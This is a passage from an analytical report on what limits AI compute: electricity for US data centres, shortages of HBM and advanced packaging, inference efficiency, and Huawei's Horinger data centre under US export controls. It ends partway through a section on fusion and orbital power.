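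CSIS reported the same problem across the largest cloud companies, and waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's biggest data-centre market. Executives who say they lack power may also want faster permits, so their spending is better evidence than their statements, and their orders suggest that they were sincere.

Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on data centres and their suppliers, count 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centres behind the meter. Buyers placed about 20 GW of these orders in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft had signed for more than 5 GW by September. OpenAI was about to open a 1.4 GW site in Texas that runs on more than 500 gas engines. Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, is installing 930 MW of turbines at one campus.

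Much less of this equipment is running. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of American IT power to be operating behind the meter by the end of 2026. Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle plans in New Mexico, shows why the rest may take time. The developer first designed two gas plants and asked for a limit of 248.9 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for one of them, 1.1 tons below the federal threshold. The state regulator decided it could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the figure to 245 tons for each plant, but withdrew both applications after 7,155 public comments and the prospect of a hearing. It switched to fuel cells, which make electricity without combustion and would emit about 37 tons a year. In August 2026 the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline, due that month, had no approved route.

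### What a year of delay costs

xAI paid more for its electricity to get it sooner. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, work out when that makes sense. They compare four ways to power a data centre of 100,000 AI chips, which needs up to 131 MW, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States:

- a grid connection, which takes two and a half to five years depending on the region;
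- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, which takes four years, three of them waiting for the turbines;
- off-grid solar panels and batteries on alternating current (AC), the kind the grid uses, which take two years;
- off-grid solar panels and batteries on direct current (DC), which also take two years.

Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), so an all-DC site avoids the equipment that converts power to AC and back, and the energy lost in conversion. On average, this makes its electricity 18% cheaper than an AC site's, a saving of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

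The usual way to compare power sources is to divide the lifetime cost of each by the energy it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power:

speed-adjusted cost = [Σ (Cₜ + Oₜ + Vₜ) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ [Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

Here Cₜ is the construction cost in year t, Oₜ the running cost, Eₜ the energy delivered, and r the discount rate, which they set at 7%. Vₜ is the value of the lost computing, which is the number of chips times the hours they stand idle times the value of one chip-hour. They value a chip-hour at $2.40, the market rent for an H100, because an owner who could not get that much from using the chip would do better to rent it out.

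At that price, leaving 100,000 chips idle loses $2.1 billion a year. The site would use roughly 0.9 billion kWh a year. In West Texas, DC solar power costs 27 cents per kWh, against 6 cents for grid power, so the owner would pay about $190 million a year extra. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, the extra cost is $2.2 billion. Getting power one year earlier is therefore worth about as much as the savings from 25 years of grid power.

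Without the adjustment, the grid is usually the cheapest option, and gas is cheaper than solar for large sites in most places. The adjustment makes DC solar the cheapest of the four options in 85% of locations and the grid the cheapest in the other 15%. The grid remains cheapest in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years. Gas is almost never cheapest, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. If gas plants took three years instead of four, DC solar would be cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

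In the median location, DC solar beats the grid whenever a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, so the result doesn't depend on the exact value. But the cost of solar depends heavily on the longest run of cloudy days, because the batteries have to last through it. At two sites with the same annual sunshine, solar costs 21 cents per kWh in Colorado and 61 cents in northern California.

The 85% figure could be off in either direction. The grid price excludes the new lines and substations that a large customer may need, which makes the grid look too cheap. But the solar estimates assume that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay and that DC equipment is available at scale, although some of the protective gear is not yet on the market. The comparison also omits fuel cells, gas engines and rented mobile turbines. xAI's turbines were running within months, far sooner than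 any of the four options, though Newkirk and colleagues point out that the supply of rental turbines is limited.

The formula also assumes that the chips exist and would otherwise be earning money, as in Nadella's case. A developer that is still waiting for its chips, or can install them at another site, loses much less than $2.40 per chip-hour when power is late. The calculation therefore gives the cost of delay when power is already the limiting factor, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

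### Whether money can buy a way round

CSIS considers electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity and access to advanced chips a secondary concern. SemiAnalysis agrees that the grid is too slow, but thinks buyers with enough money will get round it. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, take seriously Musk's aim of adding 6 to 8 GW in 2027 alone, and expect SpaceX to have built about 10 GW by the end of that year.

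Their argument depends on power costing little compared with the rest of the site. A plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion, while the whole site costs about $50 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from customers who pay for access to AI models, enough to cover the power plant in about 20 days. That looks far too high as an average. Dividing the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 by their forecast capacity at the end of the year gives roughly $10 billion per gigawatt a year. Even at that rate, six months of revenue would pay for the plant, and a buyer could afford twice the normal price to get it a year sooner.

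CSIS wrote before buyers had placed most of their orders for on-site power, and those orders fit SemiAnalysis's view better. The main turbine makers are sold out past 2030, but buyers have turned to gas engines and fuel cells, which utilities rarely want. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

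Memphis supports this view only in part. Solaris, which rents out turbines, has committed about 1.1 GW to xAI, two-thirds of its order book, which leaves fewer turbines for other customers. xAI also relied on a permit exemption that a federal judge has now rejected. Later projects will need full permits, pipelines and skilled workers, and money can't speed up decisions by courts or regulators. With 75 GW on order and about 3 GW running, it's too early to say how much of the equipment will arrive on time. For now, the richest developers can probably get power sooner by paying more, as long as they can also get the chips, but those that depend on the grid may still wait years.

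## The shortage of memory and packaged chips in 2025 and 2026

Buyers who couldn't wait for power from the electricity grid turned to gas engines and fuel cells, but AI chips have no such substitute. A handful of companies make the parts, mostly in Asia, and a new factory takes three to five years to start producing. In 2025 two of those parts, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, limited how many AI chips the industry could make. By 2026 the memory shortage had spread to phones and computers.

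### From silicon wafer to AI chip

The logic die is the piece of silicon in an AI chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic dies. It builds them on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across, using processes with names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm". A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

A logic die can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They stack dies of DRAM, the working memory found in phones and computers, and wire the layers together vertically. TSMC then sets the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very dense wiring, in a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).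 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic die and memory.

TSMC finishes a logic die roughly 16 weeks before the complete chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging runs short, finished logic dies have to wait.

Logic and memory factories depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC needs these machines for its advanced logic and the memory makers need them for their newest DRAM, so they compete for ASML's output. ASML can't raise that output quickly, because it relies on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors.

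A new plant takes three to five years because most of the work has to happen in order. The owner puts up a building with filtered air and foundations that damp vibration, then installs and calibrates the machines. Next, engineers run test wafers through hundreds of steps and adjust the process until enough of the dies work. Each round of adjustment is slow because a wafer takes months to pass through the line. Packaging lines are quicker to add because an interposer's wiring is much coarser than a logic die's and doesn't need EUV.

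### What four chip designers used in 2025

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that these four used more than 90% of advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic.

| Component | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share the four designers used |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |
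| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Advanced logic (3 to 5 nm) | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

The researchers calculated these shares by estimating how many chips each company had sold or held in stock, multiplying by the parts in each chip, and dividing by world supply. They estimated logic supply from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, and HBM supply from Micron's estimates of the market. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so that figure comes from outside analysts. The chip counts are also indirect, since companies report revenue rather than units. The estimate leaves out parts that Google and Amazon held in stock, which probably makes their shares slightly too low.

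In a later account of the same data, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of logic at about 11%. It puts their share of packaging at close to 100% in late 2024 and early 2025, and at 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded. In both versions, their share of logic is much smaller than their share of the other components.

Hardly anyone else buys HBM or this kind of packaging, so the four would have taken most of the supply even if the factories had been running at half capacity. Their 90% share therefore doesn't prove a shortage. Their share of HBM also rose partly because memory makers lost other customers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls restricted the trade and left Huawei short of memory for its own AI chips.

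The sellers provide better evidence of the shortage. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to go in them.

### Why logic was easier to get

Phones, computers and networking equipment use most of the world's advanced logic chips. An AI chip designer that needs more wafers can outbid a phone company for them instead of waiting for a new factory. It can afford to because logic dies make up only 13% to 14% of what the four designers spend on components, according to Epoch AI. If the price of wafers doubled, their component costs would rise by about a seventh.

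AI chip designers had few other customers to outbid for packaging and HBM, so they had to wait for new capacity. Packaging ran short first, and TSMC responded by raising its capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 a month by the end of 2026.

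HBM became the tighter limit during 2025, partly because each new generation of chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the older H200's. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

The move to newer processes could make logic scarce too. Most of Nvidia's chips in 2025 used versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, but its next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm, which has less capacity and is also used for the newest phone chips. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total supply stayed flat, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. Supply won't stay flat, though. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to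 spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. But a new logic plant takes at least about three years to open, so TSMC has to commit to plants well before a shortage is visible.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The companies that make HBM also make ordinary memory, so when they switch production to HBM, they make less DRAM for phones and computers. AI data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary DRAM and of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. In *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), analysts at the market research company IDC, date the start of the shortage to late 2025. They found that the cost of DRAM and NAND more than quadrupled in the year to August 2026.

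AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to the December 2026 IDC forecast described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). AI's own share may be smaller, since the figure also includes the long-term agreements. IDC still considers demand from AI data centres the main cause of falling phone and computer sales.

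| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The cheapest phones are disappearing fastest, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have little profit to give up. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects shipments from Apple, which sells expensive phones, to fall 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

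In August IDC expected phone shipments to fall 27.2% in the second half of 2026. Third-quarter shipments fell 22%, to 255.3 million phones, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). In December IDC raised its 2026 forecast but cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones, so it now expects more of the decline to come later.

The output of new AI compute kept growing about 2.5-fold a year during the shortage. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. AI companies can pay more for memory than makers of cheap phones can, so most of the visible damage from the shortage has been to phones and computers.

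But that can't go on for long without new factories. If AI buyers already have a claim on half the world's memory, doubling their share would take all of it, while their share of logic chips could double three times. IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and thinks new memory capacity will go to AI and servers first. Other industry reports put the end of the shortage in 2029 or 2030. These dates fit the time it takes to build a factory, and a new source of electricity would not bring them forward. A plant begun in late 2025, when the shortage started, would open between late 2028 and late 2030.

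### Taking a larger share of existing chips

A laboratory can grow during a chip shortage by renting chips that someone else is using, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1. How long this can continue depends on how much of the world's compute the laboratories already use. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Laboratory | Compute in use, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
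| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI disclosed its total power capacity, 1.9 GW, which the researchers converted into an estimated number of chips. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wider because Google and Meta also use AI chips for other purposes. About half of Google's AI chips go to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its own to select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

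OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold 20 million by then, but new chips take time to ship and install. About 16 million were running if that takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI therefore estimates that the three companies' share was 20% to 30%, and that the share of all five was probably less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and work in fields such as video, biology and robotics.

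The gap between chips sold and chips running also limits how much extra electricity could have helped. If every data centre had received unlimited power at the end of 2025, and every chip already sold had started running that day, running compute would have risen from 16 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, a gain of 25%. With the six-month delay, the gain would have been 67%. If training runs grew in proportion, then by the slope that Ho and colleagues measured, this would have been a one-time gain of about one to two months of frontier progress.

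Even that is probably too high, because some of the missing chips were in transit or on the assembly floor. The delay is an assumption, based partly on CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. So Microsoft could have chips it couldn't plug in while the world as a whole was short of chips.

### Serving more users with each chip

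The other way to get around the shortage is to get more work out of each chip. In inference, memory often limits a chip more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. For each new token, the chips have to read essentially all of those parameters from HBM. An Nvidia rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes at least 0.87 milliseconds.

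The rack can use the same reading to write one token for each of many users. With few users, the logic dies are mostly idle while they wait for data, so adding users barely slows the rack. In the idealised calculation, with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, this holds up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users only slows everyone down.

Software can also reduce the waiting. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the large model's weights are read from memory fewer times to produce the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

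Raw FLOP per second does not capture most of these gains. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory, the connections between them, and their FLOP per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

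That could free some of a laboratory's compute for research. If a laboratory used half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the chips serving them became 1.8 times as productive, it could move 22% of its total compute to research as long as demand stayed the same. Research would then have 44% more compute. Demand has not stayed the same, however. Chips with more memory also use more HBM, the component in shortest supply, so they help more with a shortage of packaging or electricity than with a shortage of HBM.

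### Whether demand for AI is outgrowing supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. On the supply side, it assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips were running Kimi K2.6. It adjusted its theoretical model to match 111 real tests, which reduced the output of a GB200 rack by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second. The world total depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it answers:

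| Length of request | World output, tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The researchers estimated demand by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which works out at about a million output tokens per person a day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and nearly half of them used AI daily in 2025. Those daily users would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

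At the typical length for coding agents, supply therefore exceeded even the highest estimate of demand. But the researchers expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens AI providers process had been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand would overtake supply in five months on the high estimate and in about three years on the low one. If supply instead grew 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li later measured, it would take six months on the high estimate and more than four years on the low one.

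This comparison of supply and demand is rough. It understates supply by counting only the GB200 and GB300, which had only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. But it also assumes that none of those chips were used for training or research, which overstates supply. Supply also looks too high because Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the best American models, which produce fewer tokens on the same hardware. The tenfold growth in demand counts tokens from models of every size, including the small, cheap ones that write summaries for search engines. As small models improve, they can also take over work that once needed a large one.

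Prices and rationing are more direct evidence of a shortage than the token counts. Chip rents rose 30% during 2026, and Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at busy hours. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and to be used mainly for work that justifies the price, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models. A laboratory short of compute has to choose between paying customers and its own researchers, so a shortage that begins in inference can also slow research.

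## Horinger: plentiful electricity, scarce chips

American developers have been short of both electricity and chips, which makes it hard to tell what either shortage does alone. China is the closest thing to a test of plentiful power with scarce chips. Its National Energy Administration reported about 3,350 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2024, roughly 430 GW more than a year earlier. That increase is two and a half times what the United States has added since 2010. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which contribute less at peak demand, but the American capacity available at peak demand has stagnated.

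Chinese data centres also get their power faster. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe the country as "largely free of power constraints" and report that builders there routinely finish 100 MW data centres in under 12 months. The national grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. They count just over 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 GW in the United States. China's total data-centre capacity is small compared with the generating capacity the country adds in a single year, so growth in its power supply does not indicate that AI there is about to advance.

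### What satellite images show

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the later stages from satellite images and local announcements:

| Date | Building opened | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
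| May 2026 | 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use the images to count the cooling units on and around each building. They estimate how much heat the units can remove, which gives the power of the computers inside. They leave out a third group of buildings because it has too little cooling for AI chips. To tell whether a building is running, they look for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" on the fans, a sign that the blades are turning.

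The chips are harder to count because they are indoors. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is 13% of what Colossus 2 had in June.

The cooling equipment on the four finished buildings could support 286 MW. Epoch AI counts only about 76% of that, based on the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, so perhaps 70 MW has no computers using it. A shortage of chips could explain the empty racks, but so could a shortage of customers. Everlyn and colleagues find that the Chinese industry has both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity, because developers built many older sites for small tenants.

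Horinger was slow to build despite plentiful electricity. It took 34 months to go from land clearing to 170 MW, while Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in 16 months. Huawei may have had no reason to hurry if it lacked the chips to fill the buildings, though satellite images can't show whether that was the reason.

### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, because it has fewer chips and each one is less powerful. The Colossus 2 figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for June 2026, and the chip count is the sum of the batches that SpaceX disclosed.

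| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.72 | 2.53 | 3.5 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |

Colossus 2 has 3.9 times as many chips, each 3.5 times as fast, so chip count and chip speed contribute about equally to the gap in computing power. Nvidia's chips also draw more power, so they deliver only 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt. Mainenti (2026), in *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite*, cites the same ratio from SemiAnalysis. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI used the chips' known efficiency to make its own estimate.

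Electricity can make up for inefficient chips. At Horinger's 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW of IT power to match Colossus 2, roughly half a percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024. But it would also need nearly 1.5 million 910C chips, and Huawei had sold a total of 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Horinger would therefore gain a great deal of compute from extra chips and almost none from extra power.

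Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and has more total computing power. The extra switches and optical links use more electricity, which China can spare, but each system also needs more than five times as many chips.

### What limits Huawei's production

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, to the machines that make them and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC fits 224 million in the process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC can print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times with older machines, but this is slower and ruins more chips. In a study of Huawei's plans,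 Epoch AI expects China to have no advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030, and TSMC to keep roughly twice the density until then.

Huawei evaded the controls for a while. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), it obtained about 3 million logic dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s. Chinese companies also stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the memory controls took effect. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so much of the compute at Horinger may depend on parts that Huawei can no longer buy openly.

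Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, shows the effect of losing them. It has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. In 8-bit arithmetic it is about half as fast as an H100, which is why the Horinger building due in 2028 is projected to add only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The fall is partly due to how the chips are measured, since the 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic natively and Epoch AI rates it on 16-bit speed. The best version of the 950 also has faster memory than the 910C, which matters more for inference.

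Memory is currently the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Half will use ordinary memory, which is slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 will use HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 will use HBM smuggled in during 2026. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch inferred them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

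All of this comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) put the gap at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### Huawei's prospects to 2030

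The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. To see what Huawei could sustain without it, Epoch AI modelled production with Chinese HBM alone. It multiplied the amount of usable memory each company can get by the computing power each pairs with a gigabyte of it:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
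| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects its output to grow from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of that output will work. But Nvidia's chips will improve faster than Huawei's, so the gap in total compute only halves. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

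Huawei could stretch its memory supply further by putting less on each chip. It would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's factory capacity might become what limits output. The 9-times figure is also uncertain, because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 chips will have. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's if measured by memory speed, which is a better measure than arithmetic for some inference work.

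More smuggling wouldn't close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

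Huawei plans in the longer term to stack logic dies, which packs in more transistors without finer printing. It is trying the method on phone chips first, because they are small and run cool. The first AI chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process.

### Whether electricity will decide the race later

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a more specific argument that China could overtake the United States after 2030, because by then it may have mastered advanced lithography while American developers run into worse power shortages.

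The argument is sound up to a point, since a country that solves its chip problem needs electricity to run the chips. But in 2026, all the AI chips Huawei makes could run on about 1.8 GW at Horinger's ratio. Nvidia's output for the year needs nearly 20 GW, more than the roughly 15 GW of reliable capacity the United States adds annually, although Nvidia also sells to other countries. Electricity is therefore a pressing problem for Nvidia's customers but a minor one for Huawei's.

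That would change if Huawei reached 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. If the chips were no more efficient, one year's output would need 25 to 38 GW, more than all of China's data centres need today, and a fast-growing grid would be an advantage. On Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei could reach that output in 2030 at the earliest. A lithography breakthrough around then would take longer to matter, because China would still have to build the chip factories. The delay would give American developers several more years to install the generators they have already ordered.

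China's spare power is of little use while American export controls on chips hold, but it could become very useful soon after they were lifted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in a year would provide more AI computing power than the country could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the shipment would equal 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output in 2026. The chips would need about 5 GW if they used as much power per chip as Meta's Llama 3.1 training run. If Chinese builders can keep finishing 100 MW sites within a year, they could probably put the chips to work sooner than buyers waiting for grid connections in America.

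### Other differences between the two countries

China is only a rough test because it differs in more than its supply of power and chips. Government controls caused much of the chip shortage, and they also affect software, investment and where Chinese companies build.

Nvidia's chips come with mature software, while Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. A team led by Huawei has since post-trained a much larger DeepSeek model on 910Cs. Post-training is less demanding than pre-training, but *Can Chinese silicon replace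 Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that more Chinese laboratories are trying domestic chips for earlier stages too. For now, an H100-equivalent at Horinger probably does less useful work than one in Memphis, so the 7% figure may make Huawei look stronger than it is.

Chinese companies also spend less. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to Everlyn and colleagues. The biggest American cloud companies were spending nearly $700 billion over the year. The Chinese total omits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and probably the largest spender. The controls may explain some of the difference, since they limit the chips Chinese companies can buy.

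Outsiders could also be missing large sites. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus at Wuhu, which Mainenti reports should have about 151,000 H100-equivalents by December 2027. An undisclosed site as big as Colossus 2 would need more 910C chips than Huawei had sold by March, so it would have to rely heavily on smuggled Nvidia chips.

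Chinese developers also get around the chip shortage by using a great deal of compute outside China, even though electricity is plentiful at home. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that they will have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's output for the year.

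This helps explain why Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Horinger would suggest. A developer with a fourteenth of the training compute would be about ten months behind, by the slope Ho and colleagues measured. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months, and attributes China's position to smuggled chips, rented chips and training on the outputs of American models. American authorities and laboratories moved against all three in November 2026, and Parekh expects the lead to grow to nine months as a result. If the new restrictions hold, Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei's chips, and the American lead will be better evidence of how far a chip shortage sets back a country with ample electricity.

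## Fusion and orbital solar power: what a sudden new supply would change

Huawei gains little from China's ample electricity because it lacks the chips to use it. American developers have far more chips, so a new source of power ought to help them more. Investors are backing two candidates: fusion reactors, and data centres in orbit that run on sunlight. A breakthrough in either could make electricity cheaper, make more of it available, or get it to data centres sooner, but would not necessarily do all three. The gas turbines at Memphis produced expensive electricity but were running within months. A reactor that made almost free electricity might take ten years to build, which would be too late for a developer whose chips arrive next spring.

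### What free electricity would be worth

Colossus 2 is a convenient test of the price effect because Epoch AI has estimated both its IT power, 946 MW, and its capital cost, $35.8 billion. Suppose that the site has a PUE of 1.2 and runs at full load all year, and that its owner pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or $70 per megawatt-hour. The annual electricity bill is then:

946 MW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours × $70 ≈ $0.7 billion

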